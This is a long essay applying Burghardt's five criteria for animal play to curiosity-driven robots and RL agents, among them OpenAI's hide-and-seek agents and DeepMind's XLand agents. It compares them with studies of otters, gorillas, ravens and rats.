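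Engineers could make a robot behave more like the animal by letting β fall with the battery's charge. If moving reduces the reward by 0.05 per step, a robot with a full battery gains 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 by handling the ball. At a quarter charge, β drops to 0.125 and the ball yields only about 0.04, less than the penalty for moving, so the robot does better to stay still. The designers would have built in this result, much as evolution presumably produced it in rats. It would be more interesting if an agent that selects its own β, as Agent57 does, learned to lower it when the stakes were high without anyone programming it to.

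The experimenters should also record how much the robot moves in general. If it does less of everything when its battery is low, then a drop in ball play is not specific to play. In young mink, researchers attributed the daily rise and fall of object play to changes in overall activity.

### Hungry otters

The robot might also spend more time with the ball when its battery was low. Otters do something similar. Captive otters often lie on their backs and pass a stone rapidly between their forepaws, sometimes using their mouths too. Allison, Reed and colleagues studied this in 50 otters of two species at three British zoos and wildlife parks (*The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, 2020). Every three minutes, they recorded what each otter was doing, for up to 12 hours in total, before, during and after feeding times.

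The researchers counted an otter as hungry once two hours had passed since its last meal, about the time food takes to pass through it. They saw otters juggle a median of 4.5 times when hungry and once when full. The difference was statistically significant and contrary to what the relaxed field criterion would suggest.

A camera in one group's den gave a different result. Adults juggled in 17 of 383 clips when hungry and 8 of 173 when full, between 4% and 5% in both cases. The researchers could not tell individual otters apart, so a few animals may account for most of the juggling.

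Allison and colleagues suggest that the hungry otters' juggling may be misdirected foraging. The movements resemble those otters use to get at shellfish. If juggling were useful practice for this, frequent jugglers might be expected to extract food faster, but they were no faster at getting minced meat out of bottles, tennis balls and toy bricks. The researchers caution that many of the older otters had arthritis, which could have hidden a benefit.

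Juggling could also be a stereotypy that captive otters develop while waiting for their keepers. Earlier research found that the movements vary, which fits play better. Some smooth-coated otters also broke open a food puzzle and kept playing with it instead of eating the meat, which is hard to explain as foraging.

Hunger does not rule out play here, because a zoo otter waiting for its next meal is still adequately fed and Burghardt allows for mild stress. But the study shows that behaviour that looks like play can be partly motivated by a serious need. If the robot handled its ball more as its battery ran down, the experimenters should suspect that it had learned to search for power and was applying the same behaviour to the ball.

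Hunger and the expectation of food are hard to separate in zoo otters, because both increase as feeding time approaches. Allison and colleagues propose feeding the otters at random times. Experimenters could vary the robot's charge level and the time until its next recharge independently. If the robot handled the ball most just before a scheduled recharge, even with a nearly full battery, anticipation would be a better explanation than need.

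## Difference from serious behaviour, and repetition without stereotypy

Burghardt's third criterion is that playful movements differ from the serious ones they resemble, and his fourth is that the animal repeats them without falling into a rigid routine. A good recording is enough to check both, whereas experimenters would have to run down a robot's battery and lock its charger to learn whether it handles its ball only when relaxed. Checking these criteria is in some ways easier with a machine than with an animal, since a computer can log every movement. But the third criterion applies only if the machine also has serious behaviour for comparison.

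### How ethologists score playful movement

Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues quote a definition of play by the biologists Martin and Caro that mentions exaggerated movements, repeated movements, and sequences that the animal breaks up or performs out of order. Burghardt's wording also covers actions that stop before their usual end and actions with an unusual target, such as a Komodo dragon's attack on a shoe. Some animals also handicap themselves by making an activity harder than it needs to be. For example, a raven may lie on its side to handle a stick.

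Ethologists score these marks with an ethogram, a list of actions with a description of each. Good ethograms are hard to write, as those for cats show. Different researchers call much the same sideways, arched walk a "side-step" or an "arch", and some define play circularly, as "play". In one of the earliest studies of kittens, the researchers mostly trusted their intuition and used written criteria only in doubtful cases. They admitted they might have scored some serious encounters between older animals as play.

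In *Adult–adult play in captive lowland gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, Cordoni, Pirarba and colleagues (2022) used separate lists of actions for play and aggression. They filmed a zoo group and recorded 590 play sessions, including three rare bouts between the adult male and a nursing female, and 226 aggressive interactions. They transcribed each play session as an ordered sequence of actions, which let them count how often one action followed another and measure how much two sessions differed.

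They also calculated how one-sided each encounter was, with an index that runs from −1 to 1:

index = [(attacks by A + defences by B) − (attacks by B + defences by A)] / all actions

Suppose A attacks six times and defends once, B attacks three times and defends twice, and four other actions are neutral. The index is then (8 − 4)/16 = 0.25, a mild advantage for A. The researchers defined the same index for aggression, so an observer can check whether the animals are more evenly matched in play than in aggression.

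The weak point is the lists, which define a "play slap" as a blow with the open hand and an "aggressive slap" as the same blow delivered "aggressively". An observer therefore has to decide whether the gorillas are playing before scoring the slap. Cordoni and colleagues' two observers agreed fairly well on how to classify behaviour (κ = 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but two people can share a preconception. I expect preconceptions to matter more with a robot that has no face to read.

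### Giving a machine something serious to do

An agent trained only on curiosity has no serious behaviour to compare its play with. Sony's robot dog never bit anything to eat it or drive it away, so nobody can say its bites on the toy were inhibited or exaggerated. Comparing them with a real dog's bites would only show how closely the robot resembles a dog.

It would be better to have one agent do both the serious task and the possible play than to train a second robot on the task and use that as the standard. Two networks trained separately tend to move differently even when they learn the same task, because they start from different random weights.

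For example, a robot could spend half its training episodes putting a ball in a basket for an extrinsic reward. In the other half, it would have the same room and ball but receive only an intrinsic reward. The policy would get a signal indicating whether the task was on, much as an animal can usually tell whether it is hungry. After training, the experimenters would record both kinds of episode, hide the basket and the signal in the recordings, and have someone label the actions without knowing which kind of episode they came from. This avoids the problem with the slaps.

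They could then compare the sequences using the Levenshtein distance, as Cordoni and colleagues did. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose the labels are A for approach, G for grip, L for lift, C for carry, R for release into the basket and D for drop.

| Episode | Sequence | Distance from the first row | Divided by the longer length |
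|---|---|---|---|
| Task, first attempt | A G L C R | 0 | 0 |
| Task, second attempt | A A G L C R | 1 | 0.17 |
| No task | A G L D G L D | 4 | 0.57 |

In this invented example, the sequence without a task differs from the task sequence much more than two task attempts differ from each other, but it uses mostly the same actions. The robot approaches, grips and lifts the ball as usual but never carries it to the basket, so the final elements are missing, as they often are in animal play. If the two settings had no actions in common, the free behaviour would not be a modified form of the serious behaviour, and the comparison would fail as it did for the flies on the carousel.

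The distance does not show how the behaviours differ, so the experimenters would have to score each mark separately. Exaggerated movements would be larger or more forceful than the task requires. Redirection might mean lifting the basket instead of the ball. A robot would be handicapping itself if it used an awkward grip that it avoided when the task was on, although an agent rewarded for prediction error might do this simply because the results are harder to predict.

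A clumsy robot would also drop the ball a lot. To rule out clumsiness, the experimenters should switch the task on in the middle of a free episode. If the robot then carries the ball straight to the basket, lack of skill does not explain the earlier drops.

A sceptic could still say that the robot has learned two jobs, and that any two jobs produce different movements. A second task, such as rolling the ball through a doorway, would help test this objection. If the free behaviour differs from the behaviour in each task only as much as the two tasks differ from each other, and shows none of the marks of play, the sceptic is probably right.

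A version that needs fewer resources would use agents that explore first and learn a task later, like those in Craftax. Burghardt's word "precocious" allows this order, since young animals often play at fighting or hunting before they do either in earnest. The drawback is that the agent's skill changes between the two recordings.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a team of language-model agents writes programs that control a robot arm. During what the paper calls play, the system sets its own tasks and saves successful pieces of code. It later uses this code for tasks that people set.

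I doubt that this system would meet the third criterion. It handles tasks it sets itself in much the same way as tasks set by other people. It plans the steps, checks whether each one succeeded, diagnoses failures and tries again. Nothing in this procedure favours unfinished actions, exaggeration or detours.

### Counting bouts

The fourth criterion needs a rule for what counts as one occurrence. Bapat, Kempf and colleagues (2025) provide a good model in *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, a study of wild ravens that scavenge at an Austrian wildlife park. Many of the ravens carry coloured rings and wing tags so that observers can tell them apart.

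For one set of data, observers followed one marked raven at a time for a few minutes and recorded every behaviour they saw from a fixed list, including handling, carrying and hiding objects and offering them to other ravens. The team collected 3,257 of these observations of 163 ravens between 2008 and 2022. The people who coded the later videos first had to reach 85% agreement with a reference coder. Object play occurred in 12% of the observations, and 71% of the ravens played at least once. Play became less common with age, and in the team's statistical model the odds of seeing an adult play were less than a fifth of those for a juvenile.

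The second set consists of 488 bouts of play by 35 ravens. A bout began when a raven started to interact with an object. It ended when the bird had not touched the object for four seconds, or when it passed the object to another raven. The observer noted the bird, the object, the length of the bout and whether other ravens became involved. In 5.5% of the bouts, the raven lay on its side while handling the object.

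Researchers who study curious machines could copy most of this. The first set of data is especially important because it includes the observations without any play. A video of a robot's best moments can't show how often it plays. The ravens also had to touch the object to count as playing, whereas Haber's agent only had to be near one to be in a "play state".

Researchers can measure whether repetition is stereotyped by counting how often each action follows another. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) models children's play as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next action depends only on the current one. Older children switched more readily between a toy's functions and were less likely to persist with one. These differences came mainly from tasks with novel toys.

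The same counts give a measure of variety in bits:

H = −Σ p(a) Σ p(b | a) log₂ p(b | a)

Here p(a) is how often the agent performs action a, and p(b | a) is how often b follows a. A bear that strictly alternates between walking and turning scores 0. An agent that picks at random among four actions scores 2. An agent that repeats its last action 70% of the time and otherwise picks equally among the other three scores about 1.36.

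Random twitching gets the highest score, so a higher score is not necessarily better. A rigid routine can also score above zero. An agent that endlessly repeats the sequence ABAC scores 0.5, because A is sometimes followed by B and sometimes by C. Taking the last two actions into account lowers the score to 0.

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so a robot's pushes will differ slightly even if it does nothing but push. Small differences in force or angle should therefore be treated as weak evidence against stereotypy. Variation between whole bouts is stronger evidence, as when an agent in *Is this Machine Playing?* laid out the same cubes in a different pattern each hour.

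Experimenters can also return a simulated robot and everything around it to exactly the same state, which is impossible with a bee. With the random choices switched off and the weights frozen, the robot will then repeat itself perfectly. I don't think this should count as stereotypy, because nobody knows what a bee would do if it and its surroundings could be reset in the same way. The fair comparison is with the robot's behaviour under ordinary conditions, where the ball rarely stops in the same place twice.

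### What does it do, and what can I do with it?

The ravens most often played with leaves, sticks and other plant material, which accounted for 311 of the 488 bouts. But they played longer with rarer objects, such as bones, feathers, plastic bottles and face masks. All else being equal, a bout with plant material was about 40% shorter than one with something from an animal. Bapat and colleagues take this as a sign that ravens examine unfamiliar things more thoroughly. If so, some of the recorded play may have been exploration.

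In experiments with children in the 1960s, the psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished exploring an object, which is finding out what it does, from playing with it, which is finding out what one can do with it. *Back to Actual Behavior* describes her apparatus as a box with a lever that set off a buzzer or a chime. Children new to the box first inspected it and tried the lever. As it became familiar, they did this less and started to use the box in their own games.

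*Back to Actual Behavior* points out that in this method, which Hutt also used with autistic children, the box largely determined what a child could do and what the researchers recorded. The researchers therefore probably missed much of what the children did elsewhere in the room. A count of lever presses would be similarly limited, because it might fall either when a child lost interest or when the child started pretending the box was a bus.

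The boundary between exploration and play is not sharp. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* (2025) describes exploration as a search for information and play as having limited immediate function, but adds that play can include exploration and that each easily turns into the other. Both are intrinsically motivated, so an intrinsic reward alone does not establish whether an agent is exploring or playing.

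Hutt's distinction suggests a simple test. Experimenters could leave an agent with one toy until it can predict everything the toy does, and then see whether it keeps interacting with it, since an agent that was only exploring should stop.

### Which rewards would keep an agent at an old toy?

The fourth criterion requires only that an animal repeat the behaviour during part of its life, so this kind of persistence is not strictly necessary. Bumblebees, for example, roll balls most in their first week. Behaviour driven by a passing interest can therefore be repeated and varied enough to qualify. But if the interest always ends when there is nothing left to learn, the behaviour looks more like exploration than play.

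A novelty bonus shrinks with every visit. If the agent receives a penalty of 0.05 for each step, a count-based bonus of 1/√n is smaller than the penalty after 400 visits. Without that penalty, the agent keeps returning to the toy whenever the other things within reach have become equally familiar.

How long novelty lasts also depends on the toy. A light switch has only two states, but six different blocks can be lined up in 720 orders, so the blocks stay new for much longer. Some bonuses also reset, such as the part of Never Give Up's bonus that measures novelty within a single episode. If the designers keep the lifetime part of the bonus from shrinking to zero, the agent has a reason to pick up an old toy again in every episode.

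An agent rewarded for learning progress makes no more progress with a toy once it has mastered it, so it would return to an old toy only if its skill had declined and it could improve again. This would produce bouts of play separated by long gaps, a little like the secondary-process play that Burghardt thinks maintains an animal's skills.

The reward from empowerment need not fade with repetition. If a robot can push a ball to any of eight places, standing next to the ball earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however many times it has stood there before. But under the usual version of empowerment, it could stand there forever without touching the ball, like the agent in the middle of the grid. The version that rewards using options would keep it pushing the ball indefinitely. To earn the full 3 bits, it would have to use all eight pushes equally often and unpredictably, so its behaviour might look more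 random than playful.

Of the three rewards, only empowerment that counts the options an agent uses would clearly keep the agent active with a toy it can already predict. A novelty reward could do so if the agent alternated between the toy and other things, and a learning-progress reward could do so only if the agent forgot what it had learned about the toy.

Another possibility is to reward an agent for trying new tasks with the old toy. Zhang and colleagues' system scores each task it might set itself by multiplying two numbers. The first is high when the robot has rarely used the required skills on the task's objects. The second is 4r(1 − r), where r is the average success rate of those skills, so it is 1 when the robot succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails.

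This rule works well for training. On simulated tasks the robot had not practised, a simple controller succeeded 23.2% of the time with no earlier play, 24.7% after 50 rounds of randomly chosen tasks, and 32.3% after 50 rounds of tasks chosen by the rule.

For play with a familiar toy, however, the second number is a problem. Suppose the robot has a skill that works 95% of the time and has never tried it on a particular block. The first number, for novelty, is 1, but the second is only 0.19, so the task scores 0.19. A task it has already attempted eight times, with a skill that works half the time, scores 1/√9 × 1 = 0.33. The robot would choose the harder, more familiar task. Once it had mastered stacking, it would have little reason to stack blocks in a new way, whereas children keep building with blocks for years after they can stack them well.

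### A robot that builds towers

Children look for surprises when they play with blocks, but by the age of five they also often build arrangements that are aligned, balanced or symmetrical. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) rewarded a simulated robot arm for doing the same.

The program takes every pair of blocks and records how far apart they are in each horizontal direction, in rounded units. It then calculates how mixed the resulting list is:

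r = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of pairs with the spacing x. The reward is entropy with the sign reversed, so it is highest when all pairs have the same spacing. Three scattered blocks usually give three different spacings and a reward of about −1.58. In an evenly spaced row, two of the three pairs have the same spacing, and the reward rises to −0.92. In a tower, the blocks have no horizontal displacement from one another, so all three pairs match and the reward reaches its maximum of 0.

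Towers earned the most reward partly because the researchers left height out of the calculation. When they included it, a vertical tower and a horizontal row earned the same reward. They describe the omission as a bias towards vertical arrangements, so the robot's preference for towers came partly from the researchers' design of the reward.

In "free play", the robot had six blocks and no task. Its reward was the regularity reward plus a small bonus for uncertainty, which it estimated from how much the predictions of several learned models differed. It used these models to plan its movements and kept improving the models during play. It built stacks and rows. Later, the researchers gave it tasks, and it planned with the same models without further training. The table shows its success rates after play with different rewards.

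| Task | Regularity and uncertainty | Regularity only | Uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three blocks | 75% | 64% | 40% |
| Pyramid of five blocks | 49% | 25% | 14% |
| Pyramid of six blocks | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Picking up and placing a block | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Throwing | 32% | 21% | 49% |

A robot rewarded only for uncertainty tended to flip blocks over, since the results are hard to predict, and it was later better at throwing. Adding a reward for regularity made it better at building but worse at throwing. The kind of play the reward encouraged affected what the robot could do afterwards.

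The robot rewarded only for regularity is the most informative case for the fourth criterion. It would arrange the blocks in a spaced row and then avoid touching anything for the rest of the episode, even though its reward never faded. Moving a block would have spoiled the pattern, and the robot could not find a better one within the 30 or so steps it planned ahead. A child who has finished a tower often knocks it down and starts again, but this robot's reward gave it no incentive to do so.

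The robot stacked blocks both in free play and on request, so a single system could provide the recordings needed to test the third criterion. Sancaktar and colleagues measured how often the blocks moved and how well the robot did on the tasks, but did not compare the sequences of movements between the two settings. I would guess that the uncertainty bonus causes some detours and dropped blocks in free play.

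In a follow-up, *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) tried to reward whatever people would find interesting. They gave GPT-4 pairs of images from a simulated world and had it choose the more interesting image in each pair. They trained a reward function on these choices and again combined it with a bonus for uncertainty. At a simulated desk with drawers, buttons and blocks, their robot handled most of the objects more often than robots trained with either of two standard exploration rewards. One of those robots mostly stretched out its arm.

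Without the uncertainty bonus, an agent in a dungeon game got stuck much as the row-building robot had. It often carried a key to a locked chest and then hovered there without opening it. Standing at the chest with the key was "interesting" and kept earning reward, while opening the chest ended the episode.

Both agents stopped because they had reached the state they were rewarded for being in. A bonus for uncertainty gets them moving again, but it too should shrink as the models improve. Neither study shows what would happen after a very long time with the same blocks.

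### Robots without a reward function

Before Georg Martius worked on the tower-building robot, he and Ralf Der tried to do without goals. In *The Playful Machine*, Der and Martius (2011) imagine creatures in a robotic paradise, with unlimited electricity, no tasks and no outside pressure, and ask why such a creature should do anything. Rolf Pfeifer warns in the foreword that if a robot only has to avoid damage and cope with disturbances, its best strategy is often to do nothing, which he calls the "lazy robot" effect.

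*Development of goal-oriented behavior in self-learning robots* (Martius and Herrmann, 2011) describes homeokinesis, a principle that balances how sensitively a robot's movements respond to its sensors against how predictable the results are. Both are needed because a robot could achieve predictability by keeping still, and sensitivity without predictability could let a small disturbance grow into wild flailing. The resulting rule keeps adjusting the controller while the robot moves.

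The results can look playful. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *The Playful Machine* describes a dog-like robot that starts playing with a barrier and eventually jumps or climbs over it. It also describes a snake-like robot that coils and jumps, and humanoids that climb when they fall into a pit and appear to wrestle when they meet an opponent.

These robots have the same trouble with the third criterion as an agent trained only on curiosity. The humanoids never fight in earnest, so their wrestling cannot be a modified form of fighting, even though it looks like one. Der and Martius suggest that engineers first let a robot move freely, then guide it gently, and only later store the useful behaviours for tasks. An engineer who did this could compare the robot's early movements with the serious versions it later used for tasks.

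Whether the robots meet the fourth criterion depends on what they do over longer periods. Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, attached various objects to a robot arm controlled by a related learning rule. The arm developed a specific pattern of movement for each object, guided only by how the object responded. However, an arm that always moved the same way with the same object would be close to stereotypy.

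Birrell, Abdulali and Iida (2022), in *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control*, studied a simplified version of this rule, partly because its behaviour was poorly understood. The simplified rule can produce a limit cycle, a repeating loop of movement. Experimenters could check for this by nudging the arm. If the arm soon returns to exactly the same loop after every nudge, its movement is more like the bear's pacing than the turtle's behaviour with its basketball.

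## Hide-and-seek and XLand agents against all five criteria

Unlike Der and Martius's robots, agents trained on games always have something to win. When we say that such an agent "plays" hide-and-seek, we mean only that it takes part in the game, as a goalkeeper plays football even if he hates the match. "Play" has another meaning, which applies to a kitten with a piece of string and doesn't require a game. The two meanings are easy to mix up. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) has "play" in its title, but states that each player's ultimate objective is to maximise its rewards.

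A game's name therefore does not determine whether its players are playing in Burghardt's sense. Rats are a useful comparison. A team including the neuroscientist Michael Brecht trained four rats to play hide-and-seek with a human experimenter in a 30-square-metre room, and the rats quickly learned both to hide and to seek, according to *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*. Wellcome Collection notes that the experimenters rewarded the rats with tickling and playful handling instead of food.

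Rats that work for food usually get through hundreds of trials in silence. *The Game That Made Rats Jump for Joy* describes how the rats playing hide-and-seek called a great deal, jumped about and were worn out by the end of a session. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that a rat would often run off and hide again when the experimenter found it, which delayed its reward. This is better evidence of play than the signs of fun. The chase may have been as rewarding to the rat as the tickling, but that would hardly count against play.

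According to the Bernstein Network, Brecht suspects that hide-and-seek lets rats practise something that mattered in their evolution. The rats still look like good candidates for play, even though they learned the game through reward and it may exercise a useful skill. A test for hide-and-seek agents should therefore not fail them just for having been trained.

### The rules of the machine game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents on a team version of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent can move, grab an object just in front of it, or lock the object in place so that only its own team can unlock it.

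Each episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 40% of these, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives the game's reward. In the remaining 144 steps, each hider receives

r = 1 if every hider is out of the seekers' sight, and −1 otherwise

and each seeker receives the opposite. Agents also lose 10 if they stray too far outside the play area. They get nothing for touching a box or a ramp, or for exploring.

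All the agents share one policy, so they always face opponents of about their own standard. When one side finds a better strategy, the other side has a new problem to solve. This produced six stages:

| Stage | New strategy | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, and shelter inside | About 25 million |
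| Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to climb into the fort | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort and jump in | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before they build | Later still |

The team had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

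### Building while the seekers cannot move

A biologist who saw only the first 96 steps of an episode from late in training might well call the hiders' behavior play. The hiders push boxes together, drag the ramps away and lock everything in place. Nobody is chasing them, they receive no reward during these steps, and the arrangement is different each time.

The other 144 steps explain it. The agents' discount factor is 0.998, so at the first step of the episode, a reward that comes just after the preparation phase still counts for 0.998⁹⁶, or about 83% of its full value. A team that stays hidden from then on has a return of

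0.998⁹⁶ + 0.998⁹⁷ + … + 0.998²³⁹ ≈ 103

while a team in full view throughout has a return of about −103. A good fort can therefore be worth more than 200, although all of that arrives after the building has finished. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first of these rewards would count for only about 0.00004, and training would have had almost no reason to favour forts.

Delayed benefits did not disqualify the young wasps' play-fighting as play. But a wasp gains at most some skill from a play fight, whereas the hiders need the fort itself. Their building is more like a bird's nest-building, which is not usually considered play even though the nest is no use until there are eggs to put in it.

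Variations on the game support this reading, because the hiders built differently when the rewards changed. In one, hiders could also earn reward by eating food near the centre while out of sight, and they built their forts around the food. In another, the food moved about within a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the whole area, the hiders built a fort big enough to enclose the square, but when it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

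The oddest result came from a game in which hiders lost reward whenever a seeker collected food. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders spent the preparation phase pushing the motionless seekers into a corner and walling them in with boxes. This protected the food very efficiently, although it looks like a practical joke out of context.

### Box surfing

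Surfing is possible because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can propel itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. A seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp onto the box, and rides it to the fort. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted forts but not surfing.

Their surprise is not evidence of play, because none of Burghardt's criteria concerns what an observer expected. Riding a box also has a practical use, since it gets the seeker to the hiders once the ramps are locked. It would be a better candidate for play if seekers also did it when there was nobody to look for. Experimenters could check this by putting trained seekers in a room without hiders, although a few rides there might just be habit. Riding that persisted through further training without hiders would be harder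 to explain by the score.

The rats' re-hiding suggests another check. A playful seeker might let a hider get away to chase it again, even though its reward would be 2 points lower for every step the hiders spent out of sight. Baker and colleagues describe nothing like this. Their seekers learned to keep hiders in view, and each new strategy helped them do so.

### Curious agents with the same boxes

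The team also gave agents a novelty bonus in place of the game's reward. When a count-based bonus depended only on where the boxes were, an agent moved around a lot and kept pushing boxes to new places. When the count also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agent and especially the boxes moved much less. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting when both used the full set of observations.

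OpenAI describes the curious agents as moving objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion", and contrasts this with the more recognisable behaviour of building a shelter. The lack of direction is a drawback for engineers who want useful skills, but a biologist looking for play would probably find the undirected agents more interesting, because their box-pushing at least serves no score apart from the bonus. This is still weak evidence of play, because the agents had no serious way of using boxes to compare it with, and movement totals can't distinguish varied handling from a rigid routine.

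The researchers then used five tests to see what the agents had learned. They trained three groups of agents on each test: one that had already trained in hide-and-seek, one that had already trained with a count-based bonus, and one with no earlier training.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Agents trained in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many boxes had gone left or right behind walls | Slightly worse than the count-based agents |
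| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as untrained agents, but learned slightly more slowly |

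The last result is striking because these agents had built shelters in a vast number of episodes. Agents from the first stage, before any fort building, did about as well on the two building tests as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was tied so closely to the rest of the game that the agents couldn't easily reuse it. This weakens the suggestion that fort building was a kind of playful practice with boxes in general, though it isn't direct evidence against play.

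### A game assembled from statements

XLand is a simulated world that DeepMind designed to contain an enormous number of games, including hide-and-seek. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built the games from predicates, simple statements that are true or false at any moment. A predicate might be that one player or object is near another, that an object is on a certain floor, or that a player sees or holds something. The negation of any of these is also a predicate.

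A goal joins predicates with "and" to make options, and joins the options with "or". For example:

g = (I hold the purple sphere and I am near the yellow sphere) or (I see my opponent)

The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when all the predicates in at least one option of its goal are true, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the opponent. With about 200 predicates, and goals of three options with three predicates each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

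The agent receives its goal, a picture of what is in front of it and a signal for whether it is holding something. It does not receive the reward, so it has to work out from the picture whether it has reached the goal.

Most randomly generated tasks would be too easy or too hard to learn from, so before training on a task, the program runs ten trial episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It keeps the task only if the agent rarely gets a high score, the agent almost always beats the random policy by some margin, and the random policy does badly. One possible setting rejects any task on which the agent scores above 450 in even one of the ten trials. The thresholds also change during training. Several agents learn side by side, each with its own thresholds, and the program occasionally replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly alters the copy's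 thresholds.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, and trained alongside the best agents from all earlier ones. The first two generations used a different reward from the ordinary one used in the last three.

### Doing and undoing

The different objective is called self reward-play. It rewards the agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing what it has done, then for reaching the goal again, and so on without a reset. If rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t, the new one is

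rₜˢʳᵖ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

This is 1 whenever the goal has just become true or just stopped being true, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal is for a purple sphere to be near a yellow pyramid. The table compares two invented agents over eight steps, without discounting.

| What the agent does | Ordinary reward at each step | Ordinary total | Self reward-play total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings them together and stops | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 6 | 1 |
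| Keeps joining and separating them | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 3 | 6 |

The discount factor drops to zero at every change, so later rewards don't count and the agent does best to make the next change as soon as possible.

The purpose of self reward-play was exploration. An agent with the ordinary reward has an incentive to leave things alone once it might have reached its goal, because any movement could lose it the reward. Self reward-play removes this incentive and gives the agent problems it can probably solve, since it usually made the changes it has to reverse. It can be seen as a one-agent version of asymmetric self-play, in which one agent changes something and a second agent must undo or repeat the change.

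After two generations, the best agent got at least one step of reward in 91% of the test tasks, a measure that Stooke and colleagues call participation. But on its worst tenth of tasks, it got no more than 23% of an estimated best score (its 10th-percentile score). The final agent, trained on the ordinary reward, reached 95% participation and a 10th-percentile score of 82%. The tasks it never scored on were ones a person could not have done either. After the second generation, the agents therefore improved mostly by scoring higher on tasks rather than by scoring on more of them.

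The doing and undoing may be play. It resembles a toddler filling a bucket with sand, tipping it out and filling it again, which most people would call playing. A better reason is that separating the sphere and the pyramid lowers the game's own score, which is separate from the reward that drives the behaviour. An agent that reached its goal at step 100 and stayed there would score about 800, while one that switched back and forth at every step would score about 400. The behaviour is therefore incompletely functional in a way that the hiders' fort-building is not.

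Self reward-play also has a serious counterpart. Later generations pursued the same kinds of goal and learned to keep them satisfied, so the earlier behaviour resembles the serious form without its last element, holding on to the result. It also came first, as play often does in young animals. The comparison would be closer if one agent did both, but the third generation only started out by imitating the second, so it is more like a successor than the same individual grown up.

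The first argument against calling this play is that the agent doesn't choose its goals. The program supplies both the goal and its opposite, and the agent would receive no reward for doing something else with the sphere, even if it found that more interesting. The zero discount also creates time pressure, so self reward-play somewhat resembles a drill in which a coach keeps telling a player to pick up a ball and put it down faster.

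Time pressure should also make the behaviour more rigid. If the goal is to hold a sphere, the quickest way to earn reward is to grab it, let go and grab it again on the same spot. If the goal is to see an opponent, the agent can keep turning towards the opponent and away. Movements like these would be close to stereotypy. The formula also rewards changes the agent did not cause, so an agent could earn reward by standing still while an opponent moved in and out of view.

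On balance, self reward-play is the closest thing to play in the system, but mainly because of its structure. Engineers could make it more playful by letting the agent choose which change to make and undo, and by no longer rewarding speed. Researchers could then check recordings to see whether the agent kept finding new ways to bring the sphere and the pyramid together.

### What the agent does once it is rewarded

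Stooke and colleagues describe several episodes in which the trained agent appears to experiment. In one, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent brought all three together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly until, about 50 seconds into the episode, it happened on an arrangement that worked. It then looked again and left the cubes alone.

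The paper says that the agent "plays with the objects" when it does not know the solution. The rearranging is varied, and a short clip of it would look like a child with blocks. But it began because the agent had not reached its goal, and it stopped once the agent had. A child at play might well have carried on. In Hutt's terms, the agent was finding out how to get the cubes into a required position, rather than what else it could do with them.

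In another episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. After looking around, it began to throw objects about, and one of them, a slab, landed leaning against the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget that holds objects still for five seconds, then walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or may have learned to stir things up when nothing else works. DeepMind says more generally that the agents' intentions are hard to pinpoint, and that many of their behaviours look accidental although they occur consistently.

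This agent threw things around when it was stuck, which is roughly the opposite of a relaxed field. A playful agent might also throw things around, but if we compare this behavior to an animal's at all, frustration would be a better comparison than play.

In a third task, the agent had to keep a sphere from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, without holding it. An agent from the fourth generation repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere. It collected a little reward each time the sphere was in the air, but a clip of this can mislead viewers because it looks like someone amusing themselves with a ball. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope, often trapped it between its body and a wall, and then stood still for the rest of the episode.

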